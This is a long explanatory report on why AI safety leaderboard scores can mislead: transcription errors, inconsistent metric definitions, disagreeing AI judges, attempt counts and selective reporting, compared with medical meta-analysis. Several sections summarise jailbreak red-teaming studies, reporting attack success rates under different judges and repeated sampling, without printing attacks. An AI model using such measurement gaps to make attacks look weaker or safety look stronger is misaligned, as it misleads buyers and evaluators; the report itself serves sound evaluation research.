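Each score needs three correct names. If the errors were independent, all three would be correct for 0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 = 66% of results. The true share could be higher or lower, because the samples were drawn from names, not results, and a few common names may account for most results. The figures may also overstate the software's accuracy, since its developers had refined the matching rules on the same collection.

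If the software fails to recognise a name, one benchmark becomes two entries, and a reader may miss a second result that contradicts the first. If it merges two different benchmarks, it creates a comparison that no tester made. Reuel and colleagues kept the list of endings short to avoid false merges. They also store the original spelling so a reader can undo a bad match.

Even when the software matches a result to the right model, it can hide a difference that matters for safety. For example, it files results for the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o under "GPT-4o" and keeps the date in a separate field. It also groups compressed copies of a model with the original. Someone who asks for GPT-4o's refusal rate may therefore get a number for a version that OpenAI has since replaced.

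### From a pooled estimate to a single score

Most copying errors don't change medical conclusions, partly because a meta-analysis averages many trials. The meta-analyses in Xu's study had 12 or 13 trials on average. If ten trials count equally and one is wrong, the pooled result is off by only a tenth of that trial's error.

Averaging also limits the effect of a copying error on a composite safety index. If an operator averages ten benchmark scores and enters one of them 15 points too high, the average rises by 1.5 points. With five scores, as in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, it would rise by 3 points. Either shift could reverse the order of two models with similar averages, but neither would move a model from the bottom of a long list to the top.

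An error in an individual leaderboard score isn't averaged out by other results. If someone enters a refusal rate of 80% as 95%, the score the reader sees is off by the full 15 points. A buyer who looks up one model on one benchmark is like a doctor who reads only one study's result in a meta-analysis.

The chance of meeting an error grows with the number of scores a reader uses. If 17% of copied entries are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that five entries include at least one error is

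1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ = 1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. This is probably too pessimistic for a leaderboard, because Xu's 17% applies to a trial entry with four numbers, any of which could be wrong. Spread evenly over the four, it corresponds to an error rate of about 4.6% per number, and five numbers would then include an error 21% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, which language models may already beat on clean tables, the figure would be 5%.

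Errors also tend to cluster. If the errors Xu's team found had fallen at random, about 90% of meta-analyses of average size would have contained at least one, but the team found errors in only 67% of meta-analyses. Part of the gap exists because many meta-analyses are smaller than average, and careless reviewers probably explain some of the rest. Automatic extraction could make errors cluster even more, because a faulty rule for reading one website would affect every score from it. A uniform fault might not change the order of models within that source but could still invalidate comparisons with other sources.

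Rankings have a further weakness that averages lack. Correcting the errors in Xu's sample made the estimated effect smaller in 52% of meta-analyses and larger in 48%, so the errors had no strong overall direction. But a list of the best results doesn't treat high and low errors alike. Suppose 20 methods have true safety scores between 70 and 80, and each copied score has a 5% chance of being off by 15 points, equally often upward and downward. A score that is 15 points too low drops out of sight, while one that is 15 points too high goes straight to the top. The chance of at least one upward error among the 20 is

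1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 0.40

The best score on the list would therefore be wrong 40% of the time, even though only 5% of all the scores were wrong. This problem can affect a site such as Wizwand, which displays the best result for each benchmark, or a journalist who reports only the winner.

No one knows how often these errors occur in safety tables. The medical rates come from people reading long, inconsistent trial reports, while many AI scores come from tidy tables or pass directly from one program to another. Plain miscopying is therefore probably rarer in safety tables, but mistakes over rows, versions and names may be at least as common. Measuring the rate would not take much work. Someone could draw 300 scores at random from a compiled table and compare each with its source. If 8% were wrong, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and if none were wrong, the true rate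 would very likely be below 1%. In Every Eval Ever, the results that came through alphaXiv are the obvious place to start.

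## Whether the same metric name means the same measurement

A table can reproduce its sources' numbers exactly and still mislead if the sources used the same name for different measurements. In a well-documented case from 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that it gave LLaMA 65B a much lower score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, than LLaMA's developers had published, even though nobody had miscopied a number.

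Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three harnesses. Each MMLU question has four options, and the harnesses had different rules for deciding which one a model had picked:

- The original code, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. It ignored any other word the model might have preferred.
- HELM took the model's most probable next word, so a model got no credit unless that word was the right letter.
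- The leaderboard's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Leaderboard's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B came first under two of the rules and second to Falcon 40B under the third. A simple conversion would not have fixed the comparison, because the third rule lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. GPT-NeoX 20B, for example, gained about 7 points from a score barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The harness's maintainers later changed their rule to match the original code, so old and new copies of the leaderboard can show different scores under the same metric name.

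Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, reported in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still publishing MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. The centre responded by running the test with one simple set of prompts and publishing every raw answer.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, is a simpler case because the two versions differ only in a denominator. Let L be the model's total prediction error over the text (the summed cross-entropy). Then

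perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. A text usually has more tokens than words, so perplexity is higher per word than per token. Batzner and colleagues give Llama 2 7B's perplexity on the WikiText collection as 5.4687 per token and 8.7939 per word. Researchers often use perplexity to check how much compression harms a model. Someone who measured 8.79 per word after compression and compared it with a published 5.47 would conclude that the compression had done serious damage, even if it had done none.

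The choice also changes the gap between models, because models split text into tokens differently. OPT 6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. That is twice Llama's perplexity per token and 1.4 times Llama's per word.

### What safety metrics count

Safety metrics with similar names can differ in what they count as well as in how they divide. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, with a separate sheet for the exact definition of each metric. The catalogue includes these contrasts:

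| Metric | Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safe score | NESSiE | Whether the model withholds forbidden information |
| Safety score | CASTLE | Safety for a particular user, with equal weights |
| Medical safety score | MedSafetyBench | Safety of medical answers, with unequal weights |
| Refusal rate | SafetyPrompts | Refusals of harmful requests |
| Over-refusal rate | OR-Bench | Refusals of safe requests |
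| Wise refusal rate | T3 | Declining to answer when the facts are uncertain |

Definitions of attack success rate vary as much. Some benchmarks count every successful attack, while others count repeated successes with one strategy only once. Twenty successful attacks using the same strategy would therefore count as 20 successes on the first kind of benchmark and one on the second. Other benchmarks grade the answers by severity, and a related group of metrics measures how much a defence reduces a model's vulnerability.

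One benchmark can also produce several scores from the same test run. NESSiE pairs each case where the model should withhold information with one where it should provide it. It reports how often the model is safe, how often it is helpful, and how often it is both (the joint score). A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safe score and a joint score of zero. If a model is safe in 80% of pairs and helpful in 80%, its joint score can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, so a reader can't calculate it from the other two.

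Solanke gives examples of these clashes but doesn't systematically count how often benchmarks reuse a metric name with a different meaning, so the catalogue doesn't show how many of the 195 are affected. Solanke also classifies 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories as stale, which suggests that a reader with a question about a definition will often find nobody maintaining the benchmark.

### The same answers under different judges

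Even a metric with a fixed formula depends on the judge that supplies the labels. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight known attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The first counted an answer as a success for the attack if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second used a trained classifier. The third used the model Qwen3-30B, with instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, to assess whether an answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

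For one attack, the three methods gave success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of the answers, they found that 31 only restated the request, without a refusal phrase or any help.

Strictness alone doesn't explain the judges' disagreement, because the gap reversed for another attack, where the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and Qwen3-30B found 56. The study doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received, so differences in the answers they scored may explain part of these gaps. The reversals affect the ranking of attacks, but all three methods ranked Vicuna 7B as the easiest of the three models to break.

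*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. Five of the judges ran on the same AI model, so their results differed because of their instructions and scoring rules. JADES matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the 400 answers in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT was second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

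Two judges can report similar success rates and still disagree about which answers are dangerous. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge matched the human labels for 85.5% of the 330 answers. People had labelled only 73 of those answers as successes, so labelling every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge correctly identified about 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and wrongly labelled about 30 other answers as successes. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, while mislabelling 48 answers.

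Each of Mu's datasets came from researchers who had also proposed one of the six judges, so a dataset and the judge from the same researchers may share assumptions about what counts as success. This objection is weaker for JADES, which also came first on the dataset from the researchers who proposed JailMeter, a rival judge.

#### The wording of the judge's instructions

Naming the judge model does not fully specify the judge, because its instructions can also differ. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of its instructions and had it label the same answers from six models to HarmBench's 400 requests. All twelve versions used the same definition of harm. They varied in whether they told the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately and whether they gave it the role of an experienced safety evaluator,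 and each of the four combinations came in three paraphrases.

The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Paraphrasing alone moved it by as much as 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points.

The rankings varied less than the scores. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two versions of the instructions disagreed on average about the order of slightly fewer than one pair. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve versions. The disagreements were in the middle of the list, where one version put GLM-5 at 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 5.8%, while another put them at 15.0% and 16.8%.

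Copyright requests caused most of the variation. Their harmful rate differed by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's differed by more than 5.4. The difference for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, so a reader interested in weapons has less reason to worry about the judge's wording than one who looks only at the overall score. Wording probably matters most where the verdict is debatable, which may explain why Messing found that it hardly mattered for AILuminate answers, most of which were plainly safe.

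Zhang's second experiment used three different judges, but Zhang acknowledges that its design mixes the effect of the judge with the effect of the instructions. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers as harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 7.9%. This difference doesn't show that GLM-5 is stricter, because GLM-5 had received the four versions of the instructions that tended to produce the highest rates. Sonnet averaged 17% with those same four versions in the first experiment. The study also has no human labels, so it cannot establish which version of the instructions is best.

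Writing a clearer definition of harm may not solve the problem. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their existing one. If a hospital supplied its own safety policy to such a judge, the score might mostly reflect the judge's general idea of safety.

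#### Uneven mistakes and human disagreement

An AI judge's mistakes distort results most when they are concentrated in a few models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines whether safety training makes models withhold cultural knowledge. An AI judge had labelled 218,901 answers from 26 models as refusals, but a second check found that 36.5% were probably not refusals. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and confirmed that 89% were mislabelled. Correcting the labels barely changed most models' results, but for one small model, FANAR-1.9B, the apparent effect of safety training fell from 20.5% to 1.9%, because the judge had labelled its long, hedging, off-topic answers as refusals.

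Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa corrects for this, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, reports a kappa of 0.61 between its AI judge and people and 0.56 between two people. With a different cutoff between success and failure, the figures were 0.57 and 0.69. The comparison between people covered only 50 answers, so the gaps between these figures are imprecise. But the two people disagreed on some answers under both cutoffs, which shows that replacing the AI judge with a person would not remove the disagreement.

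Agreement between judges also depends on how fine the labels are. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two AI judges from different model families each label more than 7 million answers. On borderline answers, the judges agreed substantially more often when choosing between safe and unsafe than when choosing among three categories. This makes scores that rely on finer distinctions, such as between a full and a partial refusal, harder to compare across judges.

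### The same requests with different attempts or formats

Changing how many answers an attack is allowed per request can reverse a ranking, even when the judge stays the same. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack on Vicuna succeeded for 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while another succeeded for 32% with only one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. They had also simplified the first attack's search, so the number of answers may explain only part of the change.

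They then sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. With one answer per request, all three scoring methods gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, the refusal-phrase list gave 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Repeated attempts do find more harmful answers, as Chouldechova and colleagues had shown, but they also create 100 chances per request for a weak scoring method to count nonsense as a harmful answer.

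Changing the format of a question can matter as much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions, once as multiple choice and once without the answer options.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% |
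| MMLU | General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Models scored higher on the three safety benchmarks and lower on general knowledge when the questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 had the best multiple-choice score and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best open-ended score. A program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. They don't necessarily mean that the models behaved more safely in one format than in the other.

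Software around a model can change the format without the tester noticing. Gringras also ran six models inside a program that splits a question into smaller tasks and passes them to copies of the model, usually without the answer options. On one set of sycophancy questions, running inside the program lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If one leaderboard tests models directly and another runs them inside such a program, their sycophancy scores measure mostly different things.

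Gringras also found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of using an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. AI judges can also disagree about refusals. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of the answers, kappa was above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA but only 0.49 on the refusal questions, though each figure is based on only about 50 answers.

### When two organisations report the same score

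These experiments show how far scores can move, but they don't measure how often published scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues' audit produced two very different estimates of that. Of the model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. In groups of results where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, scores differed by more than that in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

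The paper treats the two figures as equivalent, but they have different denominators. About 900 pairs had results from several parties, while only 181 groups had scores that could be compared. In most of the pairs, the parties had probably reported different metrics or results for different parts of the benchmark, so the software could not check whether they disagreed. For a reader comparing two organisations' figures for the same metric, 51.9% is the more relevant estimate.

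The audit's figure may still be too high or too low for safety scores, because the 181 groups are not a random sample and the audit gives no separate figure for safety. Some disagreements may also come from the software mismatching benchmark names. In one disagreement, Hugging Face reports 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the testing group Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

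The 5% threshold ignores sampling error. Suppose two testers each test the same model on a separate sample of 100 questions, and the model gets half of all such questions right. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 7.1 points, so the scores would differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time by chance. The error is smaller if both testers use the same questions, because only the randomness in the model's answers remains.

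With more items, the threshold misses real differences. If one tester reports an attack success rate of 1% and another reports 5%, each on 500 separate requests, the gap is 3.7 standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance. The site would not flag this fivefold difference, because it is only 4 points. Many of the best safety scores are in this range. The rule doesn't work for perplexity, which has no upper limit and so no range to take 5% of.

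A better test divides the difference between the scores, s₁ and s₂, by its standard error:

z = |s₁ − s₂| / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 2. This version assumes separate samples, and calculating it requires the number of items. Across the 31 formats in Every Eval Ever, testers supplied that number for only 30% of results on average.

### Matching two scores

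Two scores belong in the same table only if they were produced with the same test items, judge, number of attempts and settings, and if the metrics agree on whether higher is better. XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, is one case where a reader has to check these details.

HELM uses all 450 XSTest prompts, of which 250 are safe. Gringras used 250 of the 450, half safe and half unsafe, and added 250 difficult but safe prompts from OR-Bench. A model that answered every request would score 56% on HELM's set and 75% on Gringras's. Comparing the number of items is not a sufficient check either, as the mismatched shop listings in the HELM rerun showed.

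Two testers are using the same judge only if they use the same model, version, instructions and score at which an answer counts as harmful. *Who Judges the Judges?* adds the rule for handling disputed verdicts. In Zhang's experiment, the judge gave no readable verdict in 4.6% of cases, about the same as GPT-4.1's entire harmful rate. A tester who counted those cases as harmful could double that rate. If both testers saved the models' answers, the simplest solution is to have one judge score both sets again.

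The reader needs to know the number of attempts per request and the rule for combining them. The settings include the exact model version, the system prompt, the temperature, the question format and any software around the model. The service that ran the model also matters, but it is missing or marked as unknown for 98% of the results in Every Eval Ever.

Direction, meaning whether a higher score is better or worse, is the easiest condition to check, and it can reverse the meaning of a score. A 95% refusal rate is excellent when the requests are harmful but terrible when they are safe.

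If two tables used different judges, their scores are not directly comparable. Models within each table can still be compared, because a judge's overall strictness affects them all alike.

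## Which results never reach the leaderboard

Even when two scores come from the same items, judge and settings, readers see only the results that somebody chose to publish. Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others because of what they show. The copying errors in medical reviews made effects look larger about as often as smaller, so they partly cancel in an average. But selective reporting usually makes the publisher look better, and pooling more results doesn't remove that bias.

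Suppose a model truly refuses 90% of harmful requests. Many testers measure this rate, each with a standard error of 3 points, but only those who get more than 90% publish. The published scores will average about 92.4%. After 100 publications, the standard error of that average will be about 0.2 points, so it will look precise even though it is about 2.4 points too high.

### Counting missing results in medicine

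Medical researchers can count missing results because ethics committees and drug regulators keep files written before a trial's results are known. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared 122 articles with the protocols of the 102 trials they reported, which ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. A protocol is the plan for a trial, and it lists the outcomes, or effects, that the researchers intend to measure.

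In a typical trial, the articles gave too little data for a meta-analysis on 50% of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes. Statistically significant results had 2.4 times the odds of being fully reported as non-significant ones for benefits, and 4.7 times the odds for harms. At the ratio for harms, if researchers fully reported half of their non-significant results, they would fully report 82% of their significant ones.

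In 62% of the trials, the researchers had added, dropped or changed at least one primary outcome, the result a trial is mainly designed to measure. Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, although Chan's team had evidence that they did. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) later reviewed studies of this kind in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias and Outcome Reporting Bias*. Across those studies, the share of trials with a changed primary outcome ranged from 40% to 62%.

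In the ORBIT study, *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials on a cohort of systematic reviews*, Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010) examined 283 Cochrane reviews to measure how much this bias matters when reviewers pool trials. In 55% of the reviews, at least one eligible trial lacked full data on the review's main outcome. For 155 of 2,486 trials (6%), the publications made clear that the researchers had measured and analysed that outcome without fully reporting it.

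In other trials, the ORBIT team had to judge from context whether the researchers had left out a result because of what it showed. In 34% of the reviews, the team strongly suspected this of at least one trial. It checked its judgments by asking the original researchers. Based on the 62 replies, the team had identified 88% of the real cases (confidence interval 65% to 100%) and correctly cleared 80% of the others.

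The team then adjusted 81 meta-analyses for the suspected omissions. The estimated treatment effect shrank by a fifth or more in 19 of them, and 8 of the 42 statistically significant results were no longer significant. These adjustments rest on assumptions about unreported results, so they are less certain than the 6%.

#### The antidepressant trials

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register with the regulator, the FDA, the trials they intend to rely on, and submit the results however they turn out. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could therefore use the FDA's files to identify all 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and look for each one in the medical journals.

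| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to be positive, while in the FDA's files 38 of 74 (51%) were. The pooled effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Even a careful reader of the journals could not have detected the difference from them alone, because the unpublished trials did not appear there.

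The drugs still worked better than placebo in the FDA's data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 with four newer antidepressants and found about half as much exaggeration. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials without a positive result, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study.

Public registries have since made similar checks possible for many other treatments. From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, but registration hasn't stopped selective reporting. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registry entries or protocols. Only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The others had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Some editors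 disputed these judgments, but both sides could consult the original plans.

### What developers choose to announce

AI tests seldom leave such a record. A developer can run a refusal test on its own computers in an afternoon and tell nobody. Most of the evidence on selective reporting in AI therefore consists of gaps in what developers publish. The developer may have withheld a bad result, but it may also never have run the test, or may have reported the result elsewhere.

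Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. A buyer who relied on these announcements could seldom compare two developers' models on the same test.

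None of the 231 benchmarks in the study tested safety or bias. But its dataset covers press releases and company blogs and excludes system cards, where developers usually put their safety results. The study therefore shows that developers don't advertise safety scores, but not that they hide them.

The 63.2% doesn't measure suppression either. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were published in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. A developer may also pick a test because it suits a specialised product. However, the developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, which gives some reason for suspicion. They could have chosen those tests for their relevance or because their models did well, and readers can't tell which from the announcements.

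Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked which of nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks developers had reported for seven prominent models. The responsible-AI group is broader than safety and includes SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
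| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for capability and 5 of the 63 for responsible AI. Only GPT-5.2 had a reported result on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, so a buyer could not have used developers' own figures to compare models on it. HELM Safety's researchers had found similar gaps in 2024.

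Stanford HAI cautions that these blanks don't mean that developers neglect safety, because they run internal evaluations and red teaming. Most of the nine benchmarks also date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer might reasonably have replaced an old refusal test with a harder one of its own, which could improve its testing but make its results harder to compare. Still, the index's co-chairs write in Stanford HAI's introduction that developers are disclosing less overall and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

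### Details missing from system cards

A system card can include a score and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. For most tests, two analysts scored the reports independently. All three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

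Between them, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight of those. No single card came close to 16. No report on an individual test met more than 11 criteria for o3 or Claude Opus 4, or more than five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the cards met the other seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

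These system cards were among the most detailed of their time, so they probably make reporting across the industry look better than it was. All three models are now old, and developers may have improved their reports since STREAM appeared.

Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its knowledge was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was uneven on one of the six because the experts had taken a harder version.

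OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version where the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the card would have seen no increase in a potentially dangerous skill, probably because the easier version could no longer distinguish between the two models.

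SecureBio published its recommended method after the system card came out, and OpenAI had stated which version it used, so this example doesn't show that OpenAI hid a worrying result. A reader can still be misled without anyone intending it, which is a reason not to treat every omission as selective reporting.

#### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also test a model with or without its safeguards and report only one of the two results. Results without safeguards show what dangerous knowledge the model has, while results with them show whether it will share that knowledge with someone who asks. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025), a review from FAR.AI, compared developers' reports on models mostly from 2024.

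OpenAI had reported safety tests of o1 both with safeguards and in versions that rarely refused. Anthropic had reported tests only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google only for versions of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Alibaba had reported only basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with safeguards. Meta stated that it had found no meaningful help for attackers in Llama 3.1 but gave no results, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

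To show why both kinds matter, Bowen and colleagues ran two tests of their own. The first measured knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger safeguards. For the second, they turned those questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
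| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with far more of the dangerous requests. o1, Claude and Gemini look similar on the compliance test, but o1 scored higher than the other two on knowledge and would be the most useful of the three to an attacker who got past its safeguards. If a leaderboard lists one model's result without safeguards beside another's result with them, it compares the first model's knowledge with the second model's compliance.

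The experiment only illustrates the point. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they substituted mild questions, and they describe the thresholds they applied to the results as arbitrary.

### Who reports safety results

Selective reporting by developers matters less if other people test the same models. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a single reporter, but that reporter was usually not the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but just 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

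This is the best evidence that developers don't control what appears in safety tables. An academic group that runs XSTest on 81 models has no obvious reason to hide a bad score for one of them. When only one outside group runs the tests, the larger worry is that it will make a mistake nobody else can notice.

The 0.8%, however, describes only the pooled record, not all the safety tests that developers run. Reuel and colleagues warn that their collection isn't a census and that the missing results may differ systematically from those it contains. A safety result doesn't count towards the 0.8% if the developer never publishes it, or if the developer publishes it in a system card but nobody adds it to the repository.

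Outside testers can report selectively too. They decide which models to test, and a researcher who invents an attack has more to gain from publishing results for the models on which it works. A company that tests models for paying clients may never publish those results. Few results in safety tables come only from developers, which makes one kind of bias less likely, but the number of unpublished outside tests is still unknown.

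### Choosing the best of several results

Selective reporting can raise a score even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are all equally safe. It tests each one and publishes only the best result. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected score is

expected best score = true score + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of versions. For ten versions, c is 1.54. With a standard error of 3 points, which is about right for a 90% score on 100 items, the best result will on average be 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points too high.

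| Versions tested | c | Expected excess with a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 |

If a developer tests ten equally safe versions of a model and publishes only the best result, it has a 10 in 11 chance of ranking above a rival that tests one equally safe model once, because each of the 11 results is equally likely to be the best. For an attack success rate, where lower is better, the published figure would be too low.

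The effect is smaller when all the versions are tested on the same items, because luck with those items raises or lowers every score together. If half of the score variance is shared this way, the excess for ten versions falls from 4.6 to about 3.3 points.

Choosing the best version is sensible when the versions really differ. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the standard error of each result. The best of ten results will be about 6.5 points above the average, half from real improvement and half from luck. If the developer tests the winner again on new items, its lead should shrink by about half, leaving the real improvement.

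The same arithmetic doesn't cover other choices a tester can make, such as how to word the judge's instructions. In Zhang's experiment, rewording them moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by as much as 24 points. A developer who tried all twelve wordings and published the lowest rate would gain far more than it could from sampling error.

#### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented AI case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It measures which answers people prefer, not safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large developers tested many unreleased models on the site and could choose which results became public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

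The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies received ratings 17 points apart, with several other models between them, so a developer could have gained several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher rating. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made that model and competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't change the fact that the private tests took place.

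The operators disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. They also said that any developer could test unreleased models, that they had disclosed this policy in 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. These are reasonable arguments for private testing, which helps developers find versions that people prefer. They are less convincing as reasons not to state how many versions a developer tried, because readers need that number to judge how much of a high score may be luck.

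New votes should gradually remove the luck from a released model's rating, if it is the same model people voted on before release. But Meta promoted the second-place rank of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the version people could download. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, so luck alone can't explain the drop.

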